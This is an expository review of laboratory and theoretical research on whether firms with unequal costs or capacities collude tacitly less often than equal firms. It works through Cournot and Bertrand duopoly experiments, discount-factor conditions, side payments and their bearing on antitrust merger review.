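# Unequal firms, capacity differences and mergers in collusion experiments

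## What collusion experiments measure and why unequal firms may collude less

Rival firms collude when they keep prices higher, or output lower, than each would choose if it considered only its own profit in a single round of competition. Collusion is explicit when the members of a cartel meet and agree on prices. Firms can also collude tacitly, without communicating, when each keeps its price high because it expects that undercutting the others would end the high prices for everyone. Antitrust law usually bans explicit agreements. Tacit collusion concerns competition authorities mainly when firms propose to merge, because a merger changes how many rivals remain and how similar they are.

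Economists have generally held that firms with unequal costs or capacities find it harder to collude. Field data are poorly suited to testing this. Darai, Roux and Schneider (2019) point out in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion* that researchers can rarely observe the marginal costs they would need to judge a price, and that they have almost no evidence on mergers that never went through. Economists have therefore built small laboratory markets in which they set the costs themselves.

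### Inside a laboratory market

*An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* (Mason 2018) reprints the instructions of an experiment that Mason, Phillips and Nowell published in 1992. The experimenters paired each participant with an anonymous counterpart in another room for the whole session. In every round, both simultaneously chose a firm's output, which the instructions called only "X", from the rows of a payoff table. A monitor carried the choices between the rooms on coloured slips of paper, and each participant then found his or her earnings in tokens where the two choices met in the table. A thousand tokens were worth one dollar. Later experiments use computers but follow a similar format. In the sessions that Fonseca and Normann (2008) ran at Royal Holloway for *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, participants typed in a price and then saw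 the price and profit of every firm in their market. They earned about £16 for an hour.

If firms know which round is last, they have no reason to collude in that round. They can foresee this, so they have no reason to collude in the round before either, and so on back to the first. Experimenters avoid this problem with a random stopping rule. Mason's participants played at least 35 rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Fonseca and Normann used at least 30 rounds and then a continuation probability of 5/6. The continuation probability serves as the discount factor, the weight that a firm puts on a unit of profit one round later. Some experimenters, including Darai and colleagues, instead use a long fixed number of rounds, reasoning that people behave much the same if the end is far enough away.

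The stopping rule changes behaviour, but people need practice before it changes much. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the probability of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round only from 49% to 62% among people new to the game, but from 20% to 81% among people who have already played fourteen complete repeated games. Participants in Mason's and Fonseca and Normann's markets played one long game each, so they could learn from round to round but could not apply what they had learned to a new game.

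### Kinds of market and their benchmarks

In a Cournot market, firms choose quantities and the price depends on their total output. In Mason's experiment, two firms with no production costs face a price of 4 − Q/24, where Q is their joint output. In the Nash benchmark, each firm does the best it can against the other in a single round, and each produces 32 units. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 24. In the competitive outcome, each produces 48 and the price falls to cost. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, describe these as the three outcomes researchers usually study, and note that firms reach the competitive one if each tries to beat its rivals rather than to earn the most. Experimenters measure collusion by how far average output falls below the Nash quantity.

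In a Bertrand market, firms set prices and buyers go to the cheapest firm. In Darai and colleagues' version, 300 simulated buyers each buy one unit, and firms tied for the lowest price split the buyers. Firms have an incentive to slightly undercut any rival who prices above cost, so when firms are equal, the Nash benchmark is at cost or within one price step of it.

A Bertrand-Edgeworth market adds a limit on how much each firm can sell. Fonseca and Normann's two equal firms face 300 buyers who will pay up to 100, and each can supply 201 units. A firm that charges 100 still sells to the 99 buyers its rival cannot serve, however low the rival's price, and earns 9,900. It has no reason to price below about 49, where it would earn the same amount by selling all 201 units. Firms do not settle on any single price above 49 either, because each would cut its price slightly to sell more. In the Nash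 benchmark they vary their prices at random between about 49 and 100, and buyers pay 66 on average. Collusion in such a market therefore means an average price above 66, since prices exceed cost even without collusion.

Competition authorities use a cruder measure, the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 0.33 for three equal firms. If two of them merge and keep both shares, it rises to 0.56, compared with 0.50 for two equal firms. The index therefore rises both when a firm disappears and when the remaining firms become less equal. This makes sense for unilateral effects, meaning the merged firm's own power to raise its price. Coordinated effects work by making collusion easier or harder for all firms. Fonseca and Normann warn that concentration measures can mislead about these effects, since theoretical work such as that of Compte, Jenny and Rey on unequal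 capacities links inequality to less collusion.

### When collusion pays

Take a firm that can collude for a profit of C each round. If it deviates, which means that it makes its best one-round move while the others still collude, it earns D once. Suppose the others respond by returning to the Nash benchmark for good, so that it earns N in every later round. With a discount factor δ, staying loyal is worth C/(1 − δ) and deviating is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Loyalty pays when

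δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The right-hand side is the minimum discount factor. A higher figure means that collusion is harder to sustain. In the Cournot market above, the numbers for two equal firms are these:

| | Own output | Rival's output | Price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both collude | 24 | 24 | 2.00 | 48 | 48 |
| Both at the Nash benchmark | 32 | 32 | 1.33 | 42.67 | 42.67 |
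| One deviates | 36 | 24 | 1.50 | 54 | 36 |

The minimum is therefore (54 − 48)/(54 − 42.67), or about 0.53. A deviation raises profit by 6 once and lowers it by 5.33 in each later round. With a continuation probability of 0.8, a participant can expect four more rounds, so the total loss is about 21. Before round 35 the next round is certain, so the loss is larger. The minimum is lower for milder collusion. At 28 units each, halfway to the Nash output, the same formula gives 0.27.

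On these numbers Mason's equal pairs could have colluded fully, but their average output lay between 24 and 32, closer to 32. The condition identifies when collusion can be sustained but does not predict that it will happen. Dal Bó and Fréchette reach the same conclusion for the prisoner's dilemma, where most people cooperate only if cooperation is still attractive to someone unsure what the other player will do.

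In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined a meta-analysis with two experiments of their own and found that collusion among equal firms declines as their number rises from two to three and from three to four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas found that this effect disappeared when they changed the payoffs to keep the gain from colluding and the temptation to deviate the same for any number of firms.

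### Why inequality should get in the way

Economists usually give three reasons why unequal firms may collude less, and a small price-setting market illustrates them. The example uses invented numbers and follows the set-up in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission. One hundred buyers each take one unit at any price up to 10. One firm produces at a unit cost of 2 and the other at 4. Without collusion, the low-cost firm sells to everybody at just under 4 and earns about 200 a round, while its rival earns nothing. If both charge 10 and split the buyers equally, the low-cost firm earns 400 and the high-cost firm 300.

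First, unequal firms prefer different outcomes, and none is the obvious choice. This is only partly visible in the example, where both firms prefer a price of 10. Where demand falls as the price rises, a firm with lower costs prefers a lower price. In a market with price 4 − Q/24, for instance, a monopolist with zero cost would charge 2, and one with a unit cost of 0.5 would charge 2.25. Dividing the market is just as difficult. Two identical firms can settle on half each without talking, but unequal firms could plausibly aim for equal output, equal profit, or the same shares as in the Nash benchmark. Total profit is largest when the efficient firm produces everything, but then the other firm has no reason to go along.

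The efficient firm also gains less from collusion because it does well without it. Its profit rises from 200 to 400, while its rival's rises from 0 to 300. If the rival's unit cost rises to 7, the efficient firm earns 500 in open competition, so it would reject an equal split at any discount factor.

The efficient firm also has less to fear from retaliation. If the low-cost firm slightly undercuts its rival, it earns 800 in that round, instead of 400 from colluding, and then 200 in each round of the price war. Its minimum discount factor is therefore (800 − 400)/(800 − 200), or 0.67. The high-cost firm would earn 600 once and nothing afterwards, which gives 0.5, the same as for two equal firms. Collusion requires both firms to refrain from undercutting, so the minimum for the market is 0.67. Ivaldi and colleagues show that giving the low-cost firm a larger share of buyers makes collusion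 easier, up to a point. In this market, the best division gives it about 57% of buyers and lowers the minimum to 0.57. If it gets more than that, the high-cost firm becomes the one tempted to undercut.

The last two reasons both depend on the 200 that the efficient firm can count on when collusion fails. Without it, the case that inequality hurts collusion would be much weaker.

### Harsher punishments and side payments

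Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, argues that rivals can take away the low-cost firm's profit in a price war. Earlier theorists mostly assumed that any deviation leads to the same price war, with the price at the high-cost firm's cost. But a price-setting market with unequal costs has many one-round equilibria. If both firms post 2 and all buyers go to the low-cost firm when prices tie, the low-cost firm earns nothing, but it would lose every buyer by raising its price. The high-cost firm sells nothing, so it loses nothing by pricing below its own cost. Neither can gain by changing its price alone. The firms can therefore use two punishments, with the price dropping to 2 if the low-cost firm deviates and to 4 if the high-cost firm does. Either way, the deviator earns zero from then on. The low-cost firm's minimum becomes (800 − 400)/800, or 0.5, the same as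 with equal costs.

The weak spot is the high-cost firm's part in the punishment, because it must post a price at which it would lose money on every sale and trust its rival to match that price and take all the buyers. Many theorists rule out such moves as implausible, and Miklós-Thal concedes that some readers will dislike them. With three or more firms, the punishers can take turns. With two, the below-cost price can be limited to a short opening phase, after which collusion resumes. Even so, this is difficult for two strangers in a laboratory who cannot talk, and they seem more likely to respond to a betrayal by simply returning to competition.

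Miklós-Thal's result also concerns whether firms can sustain any collusion, not how much they can gain from it. When demand falls with price, collusion that neither firm could improve on without hurting the other requires a price above the one the low-cost firm prefers, unless that firm makes all the sales. At that higher price, the low-cost firm gains from deviating both by winning the whole market and by charging its preferred price. The minimum discount factor for this kind of collusion stays above 0.5 even under the harshest punishments.

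Side payments, direct transfers from one firm to another, reverse this result. The low-cost firm now serves all the buyers, earns 800 and pays its rival to stay idle. The rival could still undercut, but it would make only 600 because it produces at a higher cost, while its payment comes out of profits made at the lower cost. Under the harshest punishments the minimum in this market falls to 0.43, below the figure for equal firms, so inequality now helps the cartel. Miklós-Thal lists real cases of such transfers. Dairies in Florida paid one another not to bid for school milk contracts, members of the worldwide lysine cartel that sold more than their allotment compensated the others through sales between firms, and an undercover detective in the New York refuse trade paid more than $790,000 in "dues" and compensation. Most laboratory markets allow no transfers, so their participants cannot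 benefit from inequality in this way.

Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, found that the European Commission, when it reviews mergers, sees a danger of tacit collusion almost only in markets of two roughly equal firms. Prosecuted cartels, by contrast, average six members, and Davies and Olczak report that these often differ considerably in size. Side payments may help to explain the difference, because they are hard to arrange without an explicit agreement and cartel members could talk to each other. The evidence on cartels covers only those that the authorities caught.

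## Two quantity-setting firms with unequal costs

A Cournot market with two firms gives the simplest test, because the experimenter can change one firm's cost without changing anything else. Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, compared 65 pairs of participants. Both firms had low costs in 19 pairs, both had high costs in 21, and one had low costs and the other high costs in 25. Each pair played for at least 35 rounds.

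Mason and colleagues ran mixed pairs and two kinds of equal pair, low-cost and high-cost. Having both kinds of equal pair is useful because a mixed pair differs from a low-cost pair not only in being unequal but also in containing a higher-cost firm, and higher costs might themselves affect collusion. Mixed pairs cooperated less than equal pairs and took longer to settle on stable outputs.

The slow settling makes the lower cooperation harder to interpret. A pair that takes longer to reach a cooperative output will look less collusive on average over 35 rounds, even if it would eventually have cooperated as much as other pairs. Mason returned to the data in 2018 and estimated the outputs towards which the pairs were moving. He used only the first 35 rounds of the 19 low-cost pairs and the 25 mixed pairs, so that pairs that played longer (some reached round 46) would not count for more.

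### Estimating where the pairs were heading

The price rule, 4 − Q/24, was the same for both kinds of pair. The low-cost firm produced for nothing and the high-cost firm paid 1/2 per unit. In the Nash benchmark for this market, a firm's output is

q = 8 × (4 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost),

which gives 32 for each of two low-cost firms. In a mixed pair it gives 36 for the low-cost firm and 24 for the high-cost firm. The price is then 1.50, and the firms earn 54 and 24.

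Mason related each participant's output to the outputs that the participant and the rival had chosen in each of the three previous rounds, and allowed for lasting differences between individuals. He then solved for the outputs that would reproduce themselves. If both firms had chosen these outputs for three rounds running, his equations would predict the same choices again. He took them as the long-run outcome:

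| | Nash output | Estimated long-run output | Standard error | Difference from Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm, equal rival | 32 | 29.22 | 0.95 | −8.7% |
| Low-cost firm, high-cost rival | 36 | 33.21 | 1.99 | −7.8% |
| High-cost firm, low-cost rival | 24 | 24.51 | 4.31 | +2.1% |

Mixed pairs produced 57.7 units in total instead of 60, a cut of about 4%. Equal pairs produced 58.4 instead of 64, a cut of about 9%. Low-cost participants cut output by almost exactly the same amount, 2.8 units, whichever rival they faced. The whole difference therefore comes from the high-cost participants, who on these estimates did not cut output at all. Mason concludes that the small producer "spoils the cooperative efforts of rivals".

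At these outputs, the price in a mixed pair is about 1.60, and the low-cost firm earns 53.0 while the high-cost firm earns 26.8. The low-cost firm therefore earned slightly less than the 54 it would have earned at the Nash benchmark, so its restraint benefited only its rival. In the equal pairs, each firm earned 45.7, more than halfway from the Nash profit of 42.67 to the 48 of full collusion.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The standard error indicates how far an estimate may be off by chance, and an estimate within about two standard errors of a benchmark is not clearly different from it. The high-cost firm's output exceeds its Nash level by 0.51, with a standard error of 4.31, so the data do not establish any excess. Nor do they rule out that high-cost participants cut back as much as everyone else, since a 9% cut would put their output at 21.9, well within one standard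 error of the estimate. The low-cost firm's cut in mixed pairs is only 1.4 standard errors, which leaves the equal pairs' output as the only one of the three estimates clearly below the Nash benchmark. The evidence is therefore good that equal pairs colluded somewhat and that mixed pairs stayed close to Nash. There is weaker evidence that the high-cost firm kept mixed pairs close to Nash, though Mason's plots of average choices support this, since high-cost participants produced a larger fraction of their Nash output than low-cost participants did.

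The statistical model adds some uncertainty. Mason used three past rounds because, with only two, his prediction errors were correlated from one round to the next, at about 0.20. With three, the correlation was still 0.18, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The same equations suggest how the equal pairs colluded. Mason reports that participants tended to produce less after their rival had produced more. In equal pairs, the estimated cut was about a third of a unit for each extra unit the rival had produced. A firm punishing its rival for overproducing would have raised its output, while a firm making its best one-round reply would have cut it by half a unit. The theory of collusion through threatened price wars therefore describes the participants' average behaviour poorly. Mason thinks the equal pairs' behaviour fits a rule that Huck, Normann and Oechssler call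 "win continue, lose reverse": a firm keeps moving its output in the same direction as long as its profit rises, and reverses direction when its profit falls. Two firms following this rule can reach mild collusion without planning it.

### The trouble with dividing the market

Two low-cost firms can maximize joint profit by producing 24 units each. In a mixed pair, joint profit is highest only if the high-cost firm produces nothing. Its units cost 1/2 each and the low-cost firm's cost nothing, so every unit shifted to the low-cost firm adds 1/2 to joint profit without changing the price. The low-cost firm alone would sell 48 units at a price of 2 and earn 96, compared with 54 + 24 = 78 for both firms at the Nash benchmark.

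The high-cost firm would lose its 24 by closing. If the experimenters had allowed side payments, any transfer between 24 and 42 would have left both firms better off than at Nash. Without them the firms have to share production, and the options at a price of 2 look like this:

| Division of 48 units | Low-cost output | High-cost output | Low-cost profit | High-cost profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
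| Equal profit | 20.6 | 27.4 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 82.3 |
| Equal output | 24 | 24 | 48 | 36 | 84 |
| Same shares as at Nash | 28.8 | 19.2 | 57.6 | 28.8 | 86.4 |
| High-cost firm closes | 48 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 96 |

The low-cost firm earns 54 without cooperating, so it would reject both equal output and equal profit. Of these four divisions, only cutting both firms' outputs by the same proportion makes both better off than at Nash. Two strangers who see only each other's outputs would have trouble finding this division, because they would first have to work out the Nash shares.

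Mason argues theoretically that even proportional cuts do not suit the low-cost firm. For each firm, he finds the output pairs at which it is just willing to keep colluding, given that a deviation brings a permanent return to Nash. If both firms cut output proportionally from Nash, the low-cost firm is the first to prefer deviating. A deep cut is therefore stable only if the low-cost firm gets more than its proportional share. Mason expects the low-cost firm to press for such a share and the high-cost firm to insist on a more even split, so that they find it hard to agree on a large cut.

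The division with Nash shares in the table above illustrates the first part of this. The low-cost firm gains 3.6 over its Nash profit, an increase of 7%, while the high-cost firm gains 4.8, an increase of 20%. By deviating for one round the low-cost firm could earn 61.4 and the high-cost firm 31.7. Their minimum discount factors are

(61.4 − 57.6)/(61.4 − 54) ≈ 0.52 for the low-cost firm, and

(31.7 − 28.8)/(31.7 − 24) ≈ 0.38 for the high-cost firm.

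The low-cost firm does have the stronger temptation to deviate, but the continuation probability in the experiment was 0.8, far above both figures. At 0.8, the low-cost firm would have kept to proportional output cuts of up to about 32%. No pair would want to cut that far, because total output would fall to 41, below the monopoly output of 48. The minimum of 0.52 is also no higher than the 0.53 that two equal low-cost firms need to sustain 24 units each. The temptation to deviate therefore cannot explain why mixed pairs colluded less in this market.

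Mason's argument also implies that the larger firm should hold out for a bigger share, but in the data the larger firm made all the output cuts, and its share fell slightly, from the Nash share of 60% to 58%. Mason acknowledges that standard theories cannot account for this, since they generally give the low-cost firm a larger share of collusive output. His argument still leaves the difficulty of agreeing on a division. That difficulty can arise without any temptation to deviate, if two people have different ideas of what the division should be and no way to discuss it.

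### Resistance by the smaller firm

Mason finds the same pattern in several industries. In 1982 OPEC gave Saudi Arabia, its largest member, a quota of 7.65 million barrels of oil a day, and Saudi Arabia produced 6.96 million. Venezuela produced 1.95 million against a quota of 1.5 million, and Iran produced 2.4 million, twice its quota. For 1983 OPEC cut the Saudi quota to 5 million barrels and doubled Iran's. Saudi Arabia again stayed within its quota, while Iran exceeded its new quota by 2% and Venezuela exceeded its own by 11%. During the Depression the major American oil companies could not persuade small independent producers to limit output and turned to the government for help. The Texas Railroad Commission then imposed quotas that favoured the small producers. For decades, U.S. Steel let its smaller rivals gain market share.

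Mason picked these cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often small firms cause the trouble. The producers also differ in much more than unit cost. Still, the cases resemble the laboratory result in that the large firm accounts for most of the restraint and the small ones take more than their share.

Mason offers two explanations for the high-cost participants' behaviour. One is that people dislike unequal profits. His formula for a participant's satisfaction adds γ times the gap between the two firms' profits to the participant's own profit. Taken literally, a positive γ would then mean that people enjoy inequality. The lines that follow in his derivation make sense only with a minus sign before γ:

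U = own profit − γ × |own profit − rival's profit|.

With that correction, the low-cost firm, which earns more, values its own profit at a weight of 1 − γ and gives its rival's profit a positive weight of γ. It therefore produces less than it otherwise would. The high-cost firm gives its own profit a weight of 1 + γ and its rival's profit a weight of −γ, so it produces more. If γ is 0.1, the one-round equilibrium moves from 36 and 24 units to 33 and 27. (The solutions that Mason gives for these outputs leave out a term in γ², which makes little difference when γ is this small.)

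This fits the low-cost firm's estimated output of 33.2 well and the high-cost firm's 24.5 less well, though 27 is within the wide margin of error for the high-cost firm. It does not explain any collusion, because the high-cost firm adds as much output as the low-cost firm cuts, so the total stays at 60. A dislike of inequality can account for which firm holds back, but the small fall in total output would have to come from something else, or from chance.

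The other explanation is impatience. If the smaller firm cares less about future profits, it gains less from maintaining collusion and needs a larger output now to go along with it. A small company with debts to pay may well be less patient, but this is harder to believe of participants who faced the same stopping rule as their rivals and differed from them only in their earnings tables. Mason offers no separate evidence of impatience.

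He also considers Friedman's suggestion that high-cost players take longer to notice what they could gain by cutting output. His equations could have shown such a tendency, but he finds no sign of one.

Low-cost participants could also have taken the much more aggressive step of bankrupting their rivals. Anyone who lost their whole starting balance had to leave, and the other firm then had the market to itself for the rest of the session. If a low-cost firm expanded output until the price fell below 1/2, it would still make a profit while its rival lost money on every unit. No low-cost participant drove a rival out this way, although anyone who succeeded would then have earned 96 a round. Perhaps some thought it unfair. Others may not have seen the opportunity, since they would have needed to know that their rival's costs were higher.

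### What the firms know about each other

The instructions that Mason reprints explain to participants how to read their own earnings table and do not mention their rival's. If participants did not know what their rival earned, it is hard to see how a dislike of unequal profits could have guided them. Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, tested directly whether such knowledge matters. Profitability was private information in some of their markets and common knowledge in others, meaning that both firms knew it and each knew that the other did.

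Equal pairs cooperated more when profits were common knowledge. In mixed pairs, total output was the same either way, but the low-cost firm produced a larger share of it under common knowledge, which made the market more efficient. This counts against the inequality explanation. If low-cost participants held back because they disliked earning more than their rivals, seeing how much more they earned should have made them hold back further and produce a smaller share.

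Ordinary one-round competition explains the result better. A firm that does not know its rival's cost has to base its output on an average of what each type of rival would produce. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of the Nash benchmark under incomplete information, every firm chooses its most profitable output given that average. Suppose that in the market above each firm's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2 and each firm knows only its own. A low-cost firm then produces 33 units and a high-cost firm 27. If a low-cost and a high-cost firm know each other's costs, they produce 36 and 24. Their total is 60 in both cases, but the low-cost firm's share rises from 55% to 60%. Mason and Phillips also found an unchanged total and a larger low-cost share.

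The calculation covers a single round, and people who watch the same rival for dozens of rounds can adjust to its actual output without learning its costs. But it also raises doubt about the low-cost firm's "restraint" in the 1992 data. If the low-cost participants in mixed pairs were unsure about their rivals' costs and never fully adjusted, they would be expected to produce about 33 even without colluding.

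Argenton, Ivanova-Stenzel and Müller (2024), in *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash*, put the two influences together in one study. They also used quantity-setting pairs that stayed together for many rounds, but the number of rounds was finite, with no random stopping rule. They ran three kinds of treatment:

- equal costs, with complete information;
- slightly unequal costs, with complete information;
- cost differences of varying size, with incomplete information.

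Pairs with equal costs and complete information colluded partially, as in earlier experiments. In all the other treatments, Argenton and colleagues found that individual firms' average quantities were "remarkably close to the static Bayes-Nash equilibrium predictions". Either incomplete information or any of the cost differences they tested was enough to end collusion on average.

The comparison between equal and slightly unequal costs is the most informative about inequality, because the two treatments differ only in the cost gap. The treatments with incomplete information also contained cost differences, so they are a less clean test of the effect of incomplete information alone. The earlier experiments provide a partial check on that effect. Mason and Phillips found that private information reduced cooperation between equal firms, which agrees in direction with the 2024 result. But the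 low-cost pairs of 1992 colluded to a measurable extent, and if they did not know each other's costs, their collusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that any incomplete information ends it. The 1992 participants also had no stated odds on their rival's cost, so each member of an equal pair may have assumed that the other had the same table.

### A sudden break or a gradual decline

The title of the 2024 study calls the change a "discontinuity", which is surprising because in theory incentives change smoothly as costs move apart. If the high-cost firm in the same market pays only 0.05 per unit, the Nash outputs are 32.4 and 31.2 instead of 32 each. If both firms produce 24, they earn 48.0 and 46.8, and the minimum discount factor for the pair rises from 0.53 to 0.58. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the low-cost firm would accept equal outputs of 24 until the cost gap reached about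 0.18. Above a gap of about 0.24, it would earn more at the Nash benchmark than from equal outputs, so it would reject them however patient it was. Even then the firms could collude on other terms. Escrihuela-Villar's *Partial collusion in an asymmetric duopoly* shows that sufficiently patient firms in a repeated Cournot market can always sustain some collusion, however large the difference in cost, though the least efficient firm limits how much.

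If participants responded only to these incentives, collusion would weaken slowly as the cost gap widened, and a slight gap would hardly matter. With any gap, however small, equal outputs no longer give the highest joint profit. But at a gap of 0.05 the firms earn 94.8 together with equal outputs and could earn at most 96, so two firms guided only by profit would act as if their costs were equal.

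People may not do so, because a small difference is enough to make each wonder whether the other still regards half each as the natural division. Argenton and colleagues cite Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), who found that even tiny differences in payoffs may cause large coordination failures in games where players must make matching choices without talking. Tacit collusion between equals could be fragile in the same way, because it would depend on both firms seeing one obvious division. As the firms' costs diverge, that obvious division disappears all at once, whereas the incentive to collude fades gradually.

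The 1992 experiment cannot show whether collusion breaks down suddenly or declines gradually as the cost gap widens. It had a single cost gap of 1/2, twice the level at which equal outputs stop being worthwhile for the low-cost firm in that market, so both accounts predict that collusion will suffer. Mixed pairs produced an estimated 4% less than the Nash output, which would favour a gradual decline, but the standard errors are large enough that the results are also consistent with a complete break. Fischer and Normann (2019), in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, also found that unequal pairs played essentially the Nash benchmark when they could not communicate. A sudden break therefore fits all these experiments, while a purely gradual decline fits all except the slight-gap treatment of 2024, so only that treatment distinguishes the two accounts.

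There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. First, the average could be close to the Nash quantity even if some pairs colluded, because others may have competed hard and offset them. Second, the fixed ending may matter. When the number of rounds is finite, even equal firms have no theoretical reason to collude. If they collude anyway, they rely on each other's goodwill or expect the other to wait until late in the game to defect, and a slight inequality might upset this more easily than it would upset collusion under a random stopping rule. An experiment with several cost gaps, full information and a random ending would separate these possibilities.

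## Two price-setting firms with unequal costs

Two quantity-setting firms have to settle on two outputs, and unequal costs leave them without an obvious way to choose. Two firms that sell the same product and compete on price have an easier task. They need to settle on only one price, because the experimenters' rules usually split the buyers equally when prices tie. Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental Bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, compared pairs with equal and unequal costs in this kind of market. They found no evidence that equal pairs colluded more, whereas Mason and colleagues had found that they did when firms chose quantities. If anything, the unequal pairs in Argenton and Müller's experiment settled on higher prices and earned higher profits.

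*Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (2005), a short review of past experiments, concludes that there is often significantly more tacit collusion when firms set prices than when they set quantities.

### When serving every buyer is expensive

Argenton and Müller gave their firms convex costs, so each additional unit costs more to produce than the last, as when a factory pays overtime to fill a large order. With a constant unit cost, a firm that prices above cost always wants more buyers. Orland (2025), in *Sharing rules in Bertrand duopolies with increasing returns*, notes that with convex costs a firm that wins the whole market can be obliged to serve more buyers than it wants, so two firms may prefer sharing the buyers to undercutting each other.

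In an invented example, ten buyers each take one unit at any price up to 20. Producing q units costs a firm q², so five units cost 25 and ten cost 100. Each firm must serve every buyer who comes to it. If both firms charge p, each earns 5p − 25. A firm that slightly undercuts the other earns about 10p − 100, which is more only if p is above 15. If p is below 5, a firm that shares the market loses money and would rather raise its price and sell nothing. Any common price from 5 to 15 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and each firm earns between 0 and 50 depending on the price.

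This makes collusion harder to measure, since there is no single Nash benchmark. If both firms charge 15, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone, although both earn far more than they would at 5. High prices may therefore come from collusion or from the firms settling on a more profitable equilibrium.

Unequal costs change the range. Suppose that the low-cost firm's costs are 20% below those in the example and the high-cost firm's are 20% above:

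| | Each of two equal firms | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 5 units | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Cost of 10 units | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Common prices the firm would not depart from | 5 to 15 | 4 to 12 | 6 to 18 |
| Profit from sharing the market at 20 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Profit from undercutting a rival at 20 | 100 | 120 | 80 |

A common price is an equilibrium only if neither firm gains by changing its own price, so equilibrium prices in the unequal market run from 6 to 12. Inequality lowers the highest equilibrium price from 15 to 12, and firms also need more patience to hold the price at 20. If a deviation brings the price down to 10 permanently, each equal firm needs a discount factor of at least (100 − 75)/(100 − 25), or 0.33, and the low-cost firm in the unequal market needs at least (120 − 80)/(120 − 30), or 0.44. In theory, then, inequality still makes collusion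 harder, but both figures are below the 0.5 that equal firms need when their unit cost is constant.

### Forty rounds with the same rival

According to Orland's account, Argenton and Müller ran one treatment with equal costs and two with different degrees of inequality, and each pair stayed together for 40 periods. Equal pairs did not collude more, although theory had led Argenton and Müller to expect that they would. The result also conflicts with antitrust guidelines, which commonly treat similarity between firms as a warning sign.

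The fixed length matters less here than in a quantity-setting market with a single Nash equilibrium, because firms with many equilibria can use the last rounds as a reward. In the example, two equal firms could charge 20 in round 39 and 15 in round 40, on the understanding that the price drops to 5 in round 40 if either undercuts. Undercutting in round 39 would then gain 25 and lose 50. In the unequal market, the low-cost firm would gain 40 by undercutting and lose only 30 in a single final round, so that pair could charge 20 only through round 38. Participants who cannot talk are unlikely to plan anything so exact. Still, firms in a 40-round market of this kind can show restraint without the goodwill or miscalculation they would need in a quantity-setting game with a known end, such as the one in which Argenton and colleagues saw collusion vanish with a slight difference in cost.

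The experiment did not find a difference, but this does not show that there is none. Argenton and Müller themselves say only that prices were "if anything" higher in unequal markets. The experiment counts against the view that inequality reliably prevents collusion, because neither of the two degrees of inequality produced the expected drop. It gives less support to the idea that inequality helps collusion.

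*Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs* (2009), an earlier version of the study, also varied whether participants saw only their own profits or both firms' profits. Seeing both firms' profits raised average prices and made them settle sooner when the firms had unequal costs, but made no difference to either when costs were equal.

This is the reverse of what Mason and Phillips found with quantities, where common knowledge helped equal pairs to cooperate and left the total output of mixed pairs unchanged. The example suggests a reason for the price-setting result. Participants who see only their own table may well assume that the rival has the same one, which is correct in the equal market but wrong in the unequal one. The high-cost firm is content to share at any price up to 18, so it may keep posting 15 and being undercut, because the low-cost firm earns 70 by undercutting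 at 15 and 55 by sharing. Once both tables are visible, each firm can work out that the low-cost firm has no reason to undercut at 12 or below. Price-setters can then find a price that both can keep to, whereas quantity-setters who learn each other's costs still have to find a way to divide output.

### Why inequality did so little harm

The equal split of buyers between tied firms is probably a large part of the explanation. Orland notes that Argenton and Müller used this rule throughout. Under it, two firms with unequal costs could not dispute their market shares without giving up the common price.

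Theory suggests that collusion is harder when firms charging the same price split the buyers unequally. In *Price Leadership and Unequal Market Sharing*, Dijkstra (2015) makes this argument for two firms that have no costs, choose prices from 3 to 12, and compete for a single unit of demand. If they collude at 12 and share the market equally, each earns 6, but either could earn 11 by cutting its price to 11. After a deviation, the price stays at 3 and each earns 1.5. Collusion therefore requires a discount factor of at least (11 − 6)/(11 − 1.5), or 0.53. If one firm receives only a third of the market at equal prices, the minimum discount factor for that firm, and so for collusion, rises to (11 − 4)/(11 − 1), or 0.70.

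Convex costs also reduce the gain from undercutting. In the example, an equal firm that undercuts at 20 raises its profit by a third, from 75 to 100, and the low-cost firm raises its profit by half. With a constant unit cost, the undercutter doubles its profit. Orland tested the opposite case, where average cost falls as output rises because a firm pays a fixed cost of 25 whenever it produces anything. Two firms that share the market both pay this cost. At the monopoly price, a participant expected 0.18 euros a round from sharing and 1.00 euro from undercutting, more than five times as much. Participants rarely coordinated on high prices.

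Orland also tried a rule under which a random draw gave the whole market to one of the tied firms. This raised the expected profit from collusion to 0.50 euros, and pairs then charged the same price more than twice as often. But market prices did not rise, because the pairs did not agree on high enough prices. Orland's firms all had equal costs, so the comparison provides evidence about the temptation to undercut but no direct evidence about the effects of unequal costs.

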